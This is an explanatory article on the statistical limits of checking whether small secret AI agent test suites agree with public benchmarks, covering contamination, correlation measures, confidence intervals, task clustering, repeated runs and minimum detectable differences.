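# Statistical limits on detecting disagreement between small secret agent suites and public benchmarks

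## What is compared, and what a test of agreement asks

An AI agent is a language model combined with software, called a scaffold, that lets it act over many steps. At each step it can run a command, open a file or load a web page, then use the result to choose what to do next. An agent task sets a goal in a working environment, such as a code repository with a reported bug, and a program usually checks at the end whether the agent reached the goal. A run is one attempt by one model at one task. In the simplest case, a model's score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

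A public benchmark is a test whose tasks anyone can read and run. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used example, consists of 500 bug reports from open-source software projects. A secret agent suite is a set of agent tasks whose content the owner withholds from developers and the public. Evaluators who own a secret suite often run the same models on public benchmarks and check whether the two sets of scores agree. Agreement matters most for frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, but it is also hardest to determine for them because their scores lie close together and secret suites are often small.

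### Who keeps tasks secret, and why

The usual reason for keeping tasks secret is contamination. Developers train language models on much of the public internet, so a published task and its solution can end up in the training data, and a model may then recall an answer that it appears to work out. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites an early example in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

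Government institutes, independent evaluators and benchmark companies all keep secret tasks. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them non-public. One was PortBench, CAISI's own software engineering suite, and the other was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the center built private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies for an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models. NIST (2026) has since launched a wider programme that tests AI models on blind data inside a sealed environment to limit contamination.

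Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* has 1,865 coding tasks, of which 731 are public. The non-public tasks consist of 858 held-out tasks and 276 from the commercial code of startups. Scale AI reserves the held-out tasks for later checks of whether models have overfitted to the public ones, so it planned an agreement test from the start.

Test tasks are hard to keep secret. An evaluator who tests a commercial model through its provider's interface has to send the full text of every task, and the provider could log it, as Truong and colleagues point out. The label "semi-private" on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles means that a limited number of third parties may have seen them.

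### Why outsiders turn to public scores

Someone who cannot read the tasks cannot judge whether they are fair, whether the scoring works or whether they measure what the owner claims. Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators ease this problem by publishing a benchmark's design while keeping its content private. The content is the questions, answer keys and scoring rules. The design is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it.

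Truong and colleagues take the SAT, the American college admissions test, as their model. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. AI evaluation has few equivalents to these publications. Outside researchers cannot reproduce the results of SEAL, Scale AI's set of private leaderboards, or study the errors, and Scale AI also supplies training data to developers whose models it ranks. Truong and colleagues acknowledge two opposing camps. One would publish everything and continually add new tasks to deal with contamination, while the other considers secrecy the only way to keep scores meaningful and treats reproducibility as secondary.

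Validity studies like the College Board's take years, but public scores for the same models already exist, so comparing against them is the easiest way for an outsider to get evidence. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter on evaluation, describes a procedure for this comparison. The evaluator publishes a precise statement of the ability being tested, releases public benchmarks that measure the same ability, and checks each model's private score against the score its public results predict. Real improvement should carry over to the private tasks, unlike gains from tuning to the public benchmark. The chapter calls this design aspirational, and it depends on the strong premise that both tests measure the same ability. If they don't, the scores can diverge even when both are sound.

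### Three questions about the same scores

A public benchmark and a secret suite can agree in at least three senses. The example below uses invented scores for four models that take both, with 50 tasks in the secret suite.

| Model | Public benchmark | Secret suite | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | −20 |
| B | 76% | 48% | −28 |
| C | 70% | 50% | −20 |
| D | 54% | 34% | −20 |

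Every model scores lower on the secret suite, but that alone does not show that the suite disagrees with the public benchmark, since the secret tasks may be harder. Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, reported that top models solved around 23% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified. Both are public, so secrecy cannot explain the difference.

The public benchmark and the secret suite order five of the six pairs of models the same way. The exception is B and C, where B is ahead on the public benchmark and C is ahead on the secret suite.

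Agreement can also mean that both suites show the same gaps between models. A leads C by 10 points on both, but it leads B by 4 points on the public suite and 12 on the secret one, a difference of 8 points. Suites can rank models in the same order and still differ in this way. If B had scored 52% on the secret suite, the two orders would be identical, but A's lead over B would still have doubled from 4 points to 8.

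*Does one model score lower on the secret suite than its public score predicts?* Answering this requires a rule for predicting secret scores from public ones. Models A, C and D all lose 20 points, so under the rule "public score minus 20" B should score 56%, and it scores 8 points lower. Real models seldom all lose the same amount, so an evaluator would fit a line through the other models' scores and accept some error in the prediction.

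People who suspect a developer of training on public tasks tend to have this last question in mind. A test of it can only detect a model that differs from its peers. If contamination raised every public score by the same amount, the order of the models and the gaps between them would not change, and the prediction rule would adjust for the inflation. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) suggests that such uniform inflation is common: among 188 combinations of model and benchmark, only 3 showed contamination that set one model apart from the rest. That result comes from widely used public models on standard benchmarks and may not hold for agent tasks.

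Evaluators often summarize the comparison with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, and for the four invented models it is 0.94. Spearman's is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks instead of scores, and here it is 0.80. Kendall's is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders, which here is five sixths minus one sixth, or 0.67. Agreement can therefore look excellent or middling on the same data, depending on the coefficient. None of the three would change if every model scored 20 points lower on the secret suite, and Pearson's would still be 1 if every gap between models were exactly twice as large there as on the public benchmark.

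It therefore helps to report the size of the differences as well as the correlation. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, compares ability estimates from its public and private halves. Across 47 model configurations, the two estimates had a Pearson correlation of about 0.97, and the typical difference between them was smaller than the chance error in a single estimate.

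In one agent contest, the public and hidden tests agreed more closely on average scores in one track and on team rankings in the other. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares teams' scores on 11 public and 11 hidden industrial scenarios. All teams used the same language model and competed on the software around it. In the planning track, hidden scores averaged 11.3 points below public ones, but the ranking of the 20 teams partly held (Spearman's correlation 0.69). In the execution track, the average fell by only 1.4 points, but the correlation across 13 teams was −0.13.

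### Chance error and statistical power

Two tests of the same ability would still produce somewhat different scores, because another selection of 50 tasks would suit model B better or worse, and a second run of the same tasks might end differently. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation in a score, about 7 percentage points for a score near 50% on 50 tasks.

The noise in a score shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation of how developers respond to benchmarks, makes the noise in its private test scores proportional to 1/√h, where h is the fraction of the tasks the evaluator holds out, so scoring on a quarter of the tasks doubles the noise.

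Which chance error matters depends on the claim. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government, NIST's guidance on evaluation statistics distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over the broader population of similar questions. A comparison of suites usually needs the broader kind, because the dispute is over how B, which solved 24 of these 50 tasks, would do on others like them.

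A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. For a score, it extends roughly two standard errors to either side, so the interval for B's 48% runs from 34% to 62%. The predicted 56% is well inside it. B solved 24 tasks instead of the predicted 28.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If B's 8-point shortfall is real and the 56% prediction is exact, a test at the conventional 5% significance level would detect the shortfall only about one time in five.

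### Two mistakes

One mistake is to treat noise as disagreement. An evaluator who concluded from the table that B does poorly on unseen tasks would be basing that conclusion on four tasks. The risk grows with the number of models tested. If twenty models have no real shortfall, a test at the 5% level will still flag one of them on average.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the suites agree because a test found no significant difference. According to *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a non-significant result can mean that there is no effect, that there is a real effect the study lacked the power to find, or that the data are ambiguous. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) reports that around half of scientific papers wrongly present non-significant findings as showing no effect. Among other tools, it recommends equivalence tests, which check whether a difference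 is smaller than a margin fixed in advance.

Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, avoided both mistakes. They asked GPT-4.1 to name the files that a bug fix would change, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 similar bug fixes from the same repositories but outside the benchmark. The model was right on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. The 95% interval for the 10-point gap ran from −3 to +23, which is consistent with anything from no gap to a gap of 20 points, and they called the result inconclusive.

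The contest analysis is less careful. Patel and colleagues conclude from the correlation of −0.13 that public execution scores "carry no signal about hidden performance". But with 13 teams, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.6 to +0.5, which doesn't rule out a moderately useful signal. The test's null hypothesis was zero correlation, so by treating a null result as proof, they turned a failure to find agreement into a claim of disagreement. If the null hypothesis had been equal gaps, the same reasoning would have led them to claim agreement.

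### A disagreement does not reveal its cause

Even if B's shortfall were 30 points and well beyond chance, training on the public tasks would be only one possible explanation. The secret tasks might require skills that B lacks, or the scaffold might suit B badly. CAISI notes that its own scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, probably because of differences in system prompt, scaffold and token budget. The tests might also be faulty. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes research that found as many as one in twenty benchmarks invalid.

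Even where benchmark answers did leak, a gap in scores cannot show how they reached the model. Yang and colleagues distinguish three routes: exposure in training, retrieval during the test (an agent with web access can look the answer up) and leakage through the test software. They examined nine configurations of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of agents, and confirmed leaks through the software in four.

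The 11-point drop in the contest's planning track has at least three possible causes. Teams may have tuned their agents to the public scenarios. The hidden scenarios involved types of equipment that the public ones did not cover. The organisers also took each team's best public submission from up to 50 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to fall on a retest even without tuning.

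## How uncertain a score from a few dozen tasks is

In the invented example above, model B solved 24 of 50 secret tasks, and the 95% interval for its success rate ran from 34% to 62%. Most of that width comes from the small number of tasks, so running the same tasks again narrows the interval less than evaluators might expect.

### The standard error of a success rate

Suppose a model makes one run at each of n tasks and scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Let p be its success rate over all the tasks that could have been in the suite. On a task picked at random, the outcome lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below the average with probability 1 − p. The variance, meaning the average squared distance from the mean, is therefore

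p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Variances of independent outcomes add up, so the number of successes has variance np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

Because p is unknown, evaluators substitute the observed score, p̂. For B this gives an SE of √(0.48 × 0.52/50), or 7 percentage points. The SE is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to 60% of that maximum at p = 0.9.

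The textbook interval is p̂ ± 1.96 SE, because 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, instead includes every true rate p for which the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the SE calculated from p itself. Solving for p, with z = 1.96, gives the two ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

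The centre of the Wilson interval is roughly the score the model would have with two more successes and two more failures, so it is closer to 50% than the observed score is. For B, the interval runs from 35% to 61%. The table gives the interval's half-width for a score of 50% on suites of different sizes. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public benchmark of command-line work, has 89 tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 500.

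| Tasks | Standard error (points) | Wilson half-width (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 | 20 | 30–70% |
| 40 | 7.9 | 15 | 35–65% |
| 89 | 5.3 | 10 | 40–60% |
| 285 | 3.0 | 6 | 44–56% |
| 500 | 2.2 | 4 | 46–54% |

### Why the textbook interval fails on small suites

The choice of interval hardly matters for scores near 50%. With 20 tasks, the textbook interval has a half-width of 22 points there and Wilson's has 20. The intervals differ more as scores approach 0% or 100%. If a model solves 18 of 20 tasks, the textbook interval runs from 77% to 103%, which includes impossible values, while Wilson's runs from 70% to 97%. If the model solves all 20, the estimated SE is zero and the textbook interval shrinks to the single value 100%, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty. Wilson's interval runs from 84% to 100%.

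The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a bell curve. With few tasks and a success rate near 0% or 100%, the distribution is lopsided. The estimated SE is calculated from the same few outcomes as the score. When a strong model gets lucky, its score rises and its estimated SE falls, so the interval narrows as it moves away from the true success rate.

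In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to test how often different 95% intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The textbook interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian interval came close to 95% at every size.

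The Bayesian interval starts by assuming that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the plausible rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. For 18 successes in 20, it runs from 70% to 97%, the same as Wilson's to the nearest percentage point. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one. Their main simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian interval because it draws the true rates from the distribution that the interval assumes. In simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian interval still generally did at least as well as the textbook one.

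Arawjo (2026) makes a similar recommendation in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. While building evalstats, a software package for small AI evaluations, Arawjo compared eleven kinds of interval for pass-or-fail results. One set of tests used simulated data with twelve true success rates between 2% and 98%. Another drew small samples from large benchmarks' results and treated the full benchmark score as the true rate. The table shows how often two of the 95% intervals contained the true rate.

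| Tasks | Textbook, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Textbook, real results | Wilson, real results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 96% | 85% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% | 91% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| 80 | 90% | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% | 95% | 96% |

The simulated figures look much worse because seven of the twelve success rates are at most 10% or at least 90%. A model with a true rate of 98% will solve all 15 tasks in a small suite about 74% of the time, and the textbook interval will then contain only 100%, missing the true rate. For a model that solves about half of 50 tasks, the textbook interval is only slightly too narrow. The Wilson interval is most useful when a model solves almost all or almost none of the tasks, as often happens when a suite is much too easy or much too hard for the model.

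Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval for single pass-or-fail scores. The Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian alternative, performed about as well. Both studies advise against using the bootstrap on small suites. This popular method redraws the observed outcomes at random many times and measures how much the average varies, so it also gives a zero-width interval when all outcomes are the same. The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

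### Tasks that resemble one another

Wilson's formula still treats every task as independent evidence, but agent tasks often come in groups, such as several bugs from one code repository. A model that handles that repository well will tend to fix more of its bugs, so ten such tasks give less information about the model's general ability than ten unrelated ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) multiplies the usual SE by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where V is the number of tasks from each source and ρ is the correlation between outcomes from the same source. It was tested on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics questions generated from templates. With ten questions from each of ten sources, the usual SE was about 3.4 points, but scores varied by 9.2 points from one draw to another. The correction factor of 2.77 raised the SE to 9.4. As the same number of questions was drawn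 from fewer sources, the share of uncorrected 95% intervals that contained the true score fell from 99% to 54%.

Agent tasks from one repository differ more than questions from one template, which are unusually alike. The same work grouped SWE-bench Verified tasks by repository, and the spread grew by a factor of at most 1.8 for 128 of the 129 submissions examined. But even a moderate correlation matters in a small suite. If 40 tasks come from eight projects, five from each, and ρ is 0.2, the spread grows by a factor of √1.8, or 1.34. The half-width then grows from 15 points to 20, so the suite is about as informative as one with 22 unrelated tasks.

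Correcting for this is hard when there are few groups. The usual remedy, clustered standard errors, adds the correlation within groups to the variance, but Bowyer and colleagues found that these intervals were also too narrow in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave the right coverage at every size. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* recommends estimating ρ from earlier results on a wider range of sources. Outsiders can't use either approach on a secret suite unless its owner publishes how many sources the tasks come from and how many tasks each contributed.

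### More runs do not replace more tasks

An agent's results on the same task can vary between runs, so evaluators often run each task several times and average the results. This reduces the error from that variation, but not the error from using only a few dozen tasks.

To see how much, let a model have its own success probability on each task. The between-task variance is the variance of these probabilities. The within-task variance is the variation among runs at the same task, averaged over tasks. With one run per task the two add up to p(1 − p). Averaging K runs divides the within-task part by K and leaves the between-task part alone:

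SE² = (between-task variance + within-task variance/K)/n.

Suppose that 65% of the variance lies between tasks. Running each task five times reduces the variance to 0.65 + 0.35/5 = 0.72 of its single-run value, so the SE falls by about 15% (√0.72 = 0.85). Unlimited runs would reduce it by only 19%. For a score of 50% on 50 tasks, five runs per task reduce the SE from 7.1 points to 6.0. Spreading the same 250 runs over 250 different tasks would give an SE of 3.2 points.

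Repeated runs help less when an agent is more consistent, and consistency varies. In five runs each of six mostly small models on question-answering benchmarks, Arawjo found that a median of about 75% of the variance lay between items. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 100 data-processing tasks three times. It solved 65 every time, 28 never, and the other seven only some of the time. Roughly 90% of the variance was therefore between tasks, and five runs would give an SE only about 5% lower than one run would.

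*ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of 107 operations research tasks, is a counterexample. Over three runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 47 tasks at least once but only 14 every time. Roughly half of the variance is therefore between runs of the same task, and five runs per task instead of one would reduce the SE by more than a fifth. Repeats are worth running for an agent this inconsistent, particularly if new tasks are expensive to build, but even unlimited runs would cut the SE by less than a third.

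A suite can be as small as a single task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses a simulated computer network that an agent must attack in 32 steps. In spring 2026 AISI reported 3 completions in one set of ten runs and 6 in another. The Wilson intervals for the completion rates are 11–60% and 31–83%. If the true rate were 45% for both sets, they would differ by three or more completions about one time in four, so the doubling is weak evidence of progress.

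These intervals also describe only the success rate on this network. In the formula n is 1, so adding more runs would not let AISI reduce the between-task variance, and one task provides no way to estimate it. A thousand runs would precisely measure how often a model completes this attack, but not how well it would do on a differently built network.

*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) develops another use for repeats in detail. It considers an evaluator who wants to know the average score over five runs at each of 880 coding tasks, 4,400 runs in all, but has the budget for only 1,100. It proposes running every task once and then running 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time.

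Running each task once does not show how accurate the resulting average is. If the model always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest, one run per task gives its exact success rate on those tasks. If it instead succeeds on about half of its runs at every task, the results look similar, but the average contains chance error. An evaluator with only one run per task cannot tell these cases apart and has to allow for chance error in both. If the 220 repeated tasks nearly always give the same outcome twice, the evaluator can safely report a narrower interval.

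On recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the plan gave narrower intervals than a random choice of 1,100 runs for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 31%. On recorded agent episodes, the intervals were narrower in only 6 of 144 comparisons. Cheng and colleagues also tried skipping some tasks at small budgets to make room for more repeats, but this gave wider intervals than random sampling for all 16 configurations. Even the successful intervals cover only the planned runs on these 880 tasks, so they don't reduce the uncertainty about how the model would do on other coding tasks.

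### What agent leaderboards can resolve

Anyone can check these calculations by reanalysing the results of public benchmarks. An analyst did so for Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a forum post that has not been peer-reviewed. The benchmark's leaderboard has at least five runs at each of its 89 tasks. The analyst repeatedly resampled the tasks, keeping each task's runs together, and corrected for the number of comparisons. Of the 25 pairs of agents in neighbouring ranks, 24 were too close to separate. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%.

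According to the post, 50% to 80% of the variance is between tasks, and the example above uses the midpoint, 65%. Treating all 52,104 runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been. The formula gives nearly the same ratio for five runs per task. Treating those runs as independent divides the SE by √5, to 0.45 of its one-run value, when it should be 0.85 of that value.

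The test could not separate 23% of the 325 pairs of agents. This only means that 89 tasks were too few to tell the agents in these pairs apart, although the analyst calls them "statistically equivalent". Agents next to each other on the leaderboard are the hardest to separate because their scores are closest. Most pairs further apart did differ by more than chance would explain.

The choice of scaffold often changed a model's score by more than a few leaderboard ranks. Claude Opus 4.5's scores spanned 15 points across four scaffolds, Claude Haiku 4.5's spanned 22 points across two, and Gemini 3 Pro's spanned only 4 points across four. Some of each span is noise, because a model's highest and lowest scores would differ even if the scaffolds were equally good. Scaffolds can still matter enough that Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page reports each score for a combination of model and agent software.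 An interval based on the number of tasks does not account for differences between scaffolds.

Faulty tasks also cause error that the interval does not cover. Maintainers later fixed problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench (2026), and the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold rose by 12.1%. The forum analysis used the original tasks, so some of the differences it measured may be due to those defects.

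Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, asked how much of a benchmark evaluators need to run to tell which of two agents would win on the full benchmark. Huang took completed public results, revealed the tasks in random order and applied a decision rule at each stage. Under the rule, an agent won only if resampling the revealed tasks nearly always gave the same winner and those tasks included each group, such as each code repository, in roughly the right proportion. Otherwise, the comparison stayed unresolved. A share of tasks counted as enough if at most 5% of comparisons went wrong in either direction, at most 5% ignored the required groups, and at most 25% stayed unresolved.

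| Benchmark | Tasks in full | Share needed | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (using apps through code) | 585 | 15% | 88 |
| tau-bench (customer service) | 278 | 25% | 70 |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 90% | 446 |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | more than 95% | more than 285 |

The share of tasks needed varies so much partly because agents' scores are closer together on some leaderboards than on others. In AppWorld, 128 of 153 pairs of agents differed by more than 5 points, compared with 199 of 276 in SWE-bench Lite. When Huang tested only whether one agent beat another by more than 5 points, 55% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite were enough, and 35% were enough for a margin of more than 10 points. SWE-bench Verified needed 90% at every margin, largely because the rule requires proportional coverage of its repositories. After a quarter of the tasks, the rule made few errors but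 left 94% of comparisons unresolved.

A suite of 40 tasks is smaller than any of the numbers in the table. The comparison is rough, because the tau-bench result comes from only four agents and all the numbers depend on the rule. But the numbers are also lenient in one way, since Huang treats the full benchmark's result as the truth even where a single task decides it. With 285 of the 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks revealed, 27% of comparisons were still unresolved. The resampling does not account for how few tasks remain, so even the full benchmark could not reliably separate most of these pairs if its tasks were a sample of possible bug fixes.

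### A sample of tasks or a fixed set

Researchers disagree about whether to treat the tasks as a sample. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), which studies models that sort research abstracts for literature reviews, argues that once a model has classified every abstract for a review, there is no sample and the concept of sampling error is "meaningless". Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, also treat a benchmark as a finite population of questions. Their method estimates the score on the whole benchmark from a subset and needs up to five times fewer queries than random sampling for the same precision.

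If the tasks are a fixed set, their differences in difficulty add no chance error to the score, because a repeat would use the same tasks. The between-task variance drops out of the formula, leaving SE² = within-task variance/(nK). The table compares the two views for a score of 50% on 50 tasks when 65% of the variance lies between tasks, using 1.96 standard errors as the half-width.

| Runs per task | Fixed set (points) | Sample of tasks (points) |
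|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.2 | ±13.9 |
| 5 | ±3.7 | ±11.8 |
| 20 | ±1.8 | ±11.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±11.2 |

As the number of runs per task grows, the fixed-set interval shrinks toward zero while the sample interval hardly changes, so a reader who doesn't know which one a report uses can badly misjudge the result. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists its top entry at 83.4% ± 2.2. With five runs per task and the same 65% share, the formula gives a 95% margin of between 6 and 7 points if we treat the 89 tasks as a sample, and about 2 points if we treat them as a fixed set. If ±2.2 is a 95% margin, it therefore appears to show how far the score might move if the same agent ran the same tasks again.

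Calculations of how many runs a comparison needs can also assume that all the noise comes from the runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues report running six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs, as expected under this assumption. If the 500 tasks are a sample, some noise remains after any number of runs, and a 1-point difference may remain undetectable.

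*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) recommends treating the problems as a fixed set when reporting performance on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems, and as a sample when they stand for a wider population. Some intervals designed for a sample remain valid for a fixed set but are wider than necessary. An interval designed for a fixed set must be widened before it applies to the wider population.

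The NIST guidance *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from accuracy on similar questions and estimates both with a regression model. The model estimates how difficult each question is and splits the variation in the results into its sources. If an evaluator publishes that split, readers can calculate an interval around either accuracy estimate, even if the tasks stay secret.

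An agreement test needs the sample view. On the fixed-set view, a model's success rates on 50 secret tasks and 500 public ones are two different quantities, and with enough runs almost any difference between them would become statistically significant. That significance would not show whether the model does worse on unseen tasks in general.

Nobody draws agent tasks at random from a defined population, which is a fair argument for the fixed-set view. Designers choose tasks that they can build, that a program can check and that are difficult for current models. They also revise their suites. Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks for version 4.0, two of them because the latest models always solved them, and fixed 19 others. Even with tasks selected this way, the sample-based interval shows how much a score depends on which tasks of that kind happened to enter the suite. It does not cover any bias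 in the selection, so the uncertainty about a model's ability on real work is usually larger than the interval.

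## How large a disagreement must be before it can be detected

In the invented example, model A led model B by 12 points on the secret suite but by only 4 on the public benchmark. Subtracting the public gap from the secret one gives the difference in gaps:

D = (S_A − S_B) − (P_A − P_B).

S_A and S_B are the two models' scores on the secret suite, and P_A and P_B are their scores on the public benchmark. Here D is 8 points. If both models lose the same number of points, the loss cancels out.

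### Four errors in one number

Each of the four scores has its own chance error. Subtracting a score adds its variance just as adding it would, so if the errors are independent,

SE(D) = √(SE(S_A)² + SE(S_B)² + SE(P_A)² + SE(P_B)²).

Anyone can calculate the smallest detectable disagreement from published scores and task counts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the calculation for the gap between two models' scores on a single test and notes that it works even if the models ran different random subsets of the tasks.

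Suppose two models both score 50% on a secret suite of 40 tasks and 70% on a public benchmark of 500. The standard errors are 7.9 points for each secret score and 2.0 for each public one. The four variances add to 62.5 + 62.5 + 4.2 + 4.2 = 133.4, so SE(D) is the square root of that, 11.5 points. The secret suite contributes 94% of the variance, so even an infinitely large public benchmark would only reduce SE(D) to 11.2. An evaluator who wants a more precise comparison has to enlarge the secret suite or analyse its results differently.

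### Pairing results task by task

The calculation above ignores the fact that both models attempt the same tasks. If a suite happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores rise and the gap between them hardly moves. A paired analysis takes this into account by comparing the two models on each task. The variance of the gap then becomes

SE(S_A − S_B)² = SE(S_A)² + SE(S_B)² − 2r × SE(S_A) × SE(S_B),

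where r is the correlation between the two models' outcomes across tasks. The same formula applies to the public gap. If the two standard errors are equal and r is 0.5, the last term removes half of the variance, and the SE falls by 29%. Miller's own example puts the reduction in variance at a third for the same correlation, but the formula gives a half.

For pass-or-fail tasks, the gap between two models depends only on the tasks that exactly one of them solves. Suppose each model solves 20 of the 40 secret tasks. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, both solve 15 tasks, both fail 15, and each solves 5 that the other fails. Ten tasks then separate the models, so the SE of the gap is √10/40, or 7.9 points. With no correlation, 20 tasks would separate them and the SE would be 11.2 points. The owner of a secret suite can publish how many tasks only A solved and how many only B solved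 without revealing the tasks, and outsiders can then do the paired calculation themselves.

Pairing works within a suite but not between suites, because the secret and public tasks are different. Tasks from the same code repository can favour the same model, and Miller gives a version of the paired formula that accounts for such groups.

Repeated runs reduce the SE more in a paired comparison than for a single score, because pairing cancels differences in task difficulty that affect both models but leaves the luck in individual runs. Suppose again that 65% of each model's variance lies between tasks, and that r is 0.5 with one run per task. Five runs per task reduce each model's variance to 0.72 of its one-run value. In units of that one-run value, the variance of the gap falls from 2(1 − 0.5) = 1 to 2(0.72 − 0.5) = 0.44. This reduces the SE of the gap by 34%, compared with 15% for a single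 score.

### The minimum detectable difference

A test at the 5% level reports a disagreement when the observed D is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed value would fall short of the threshold half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The minimum detectable difference at 80% power is therefore

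(1.96 + 0.84) × SE(D) = 2.8 × SE(D).

The table gives this figure for secret suites of different sizes, again assuming scores of 50% on the secret suite and 70% on 500 public tasks. The paired column also assumes a correlation of 0.5 on both sets of tasks.

| Secret tasks | Unpaired (points) | Paired (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 45 | 32 |
| 40 | 32 | 23 |
| 100 | 21 | 15 |
| 200 | 16 | 11 |
| 500 | 12 | 8 |

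With 40 secret tasks and pairing, if two models are equally good on the public benchmark, their true success rates on the secret one must differ by about 23 points, or about nine tasks, for the disagreement to be detected. Running each secret task five times would lower this to about 16 points. In the invented example, which has 50 secret tasks, the standard error SE(D) is about 10 points if the public benchmark has 500 tasks. The 8-point difference between A and B is smaller than one standard error, and its unpaired 95% interval runs from −12 to +28.

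*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates how many tasks an evaluator needs to detect a given gap between two models at 80% power. Its simulation mode allows for difficulty that the models share. But that number applies to a gap on one test. When two equally large suites have similar scores and correlations, the difference between their gaps has twice the variance of either gap, so detecting a difference of the same size takes twice as many tasks in each suite.

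These figures also depend on a correct SE. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found the standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines to be 40% to 60% too small. If an evaluator's SE is half what it should be, the real minimum detectable difference is twice the calculated one.

### Gaps on suites of different difficulty

D counts a point on one suite as equal to a point on the other. This is misleading when the suites differ in difficulty, because gaps between models shrink as scores approach 0% or 100%. The table shows two invented models on three suites.

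| Suite | Model A | Model B | Gap (points) | Gap (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 80% | 10 | 0.81 |
| Medium | 50% | 31% | 19 | 0.81 |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 10 | 0.81 |

The odds of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate. On the easy suite, A's odds are 9 and B's are 4, so A's are 2.25 times as high. The ratio is the same on the other two suites. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so A leads B by ln 2.25, or 0.81, on all three suites. An evaluator who compared the easy and medium suites in percentage points would find a D of 9 points, even though A's advantage in odds is the same on both.

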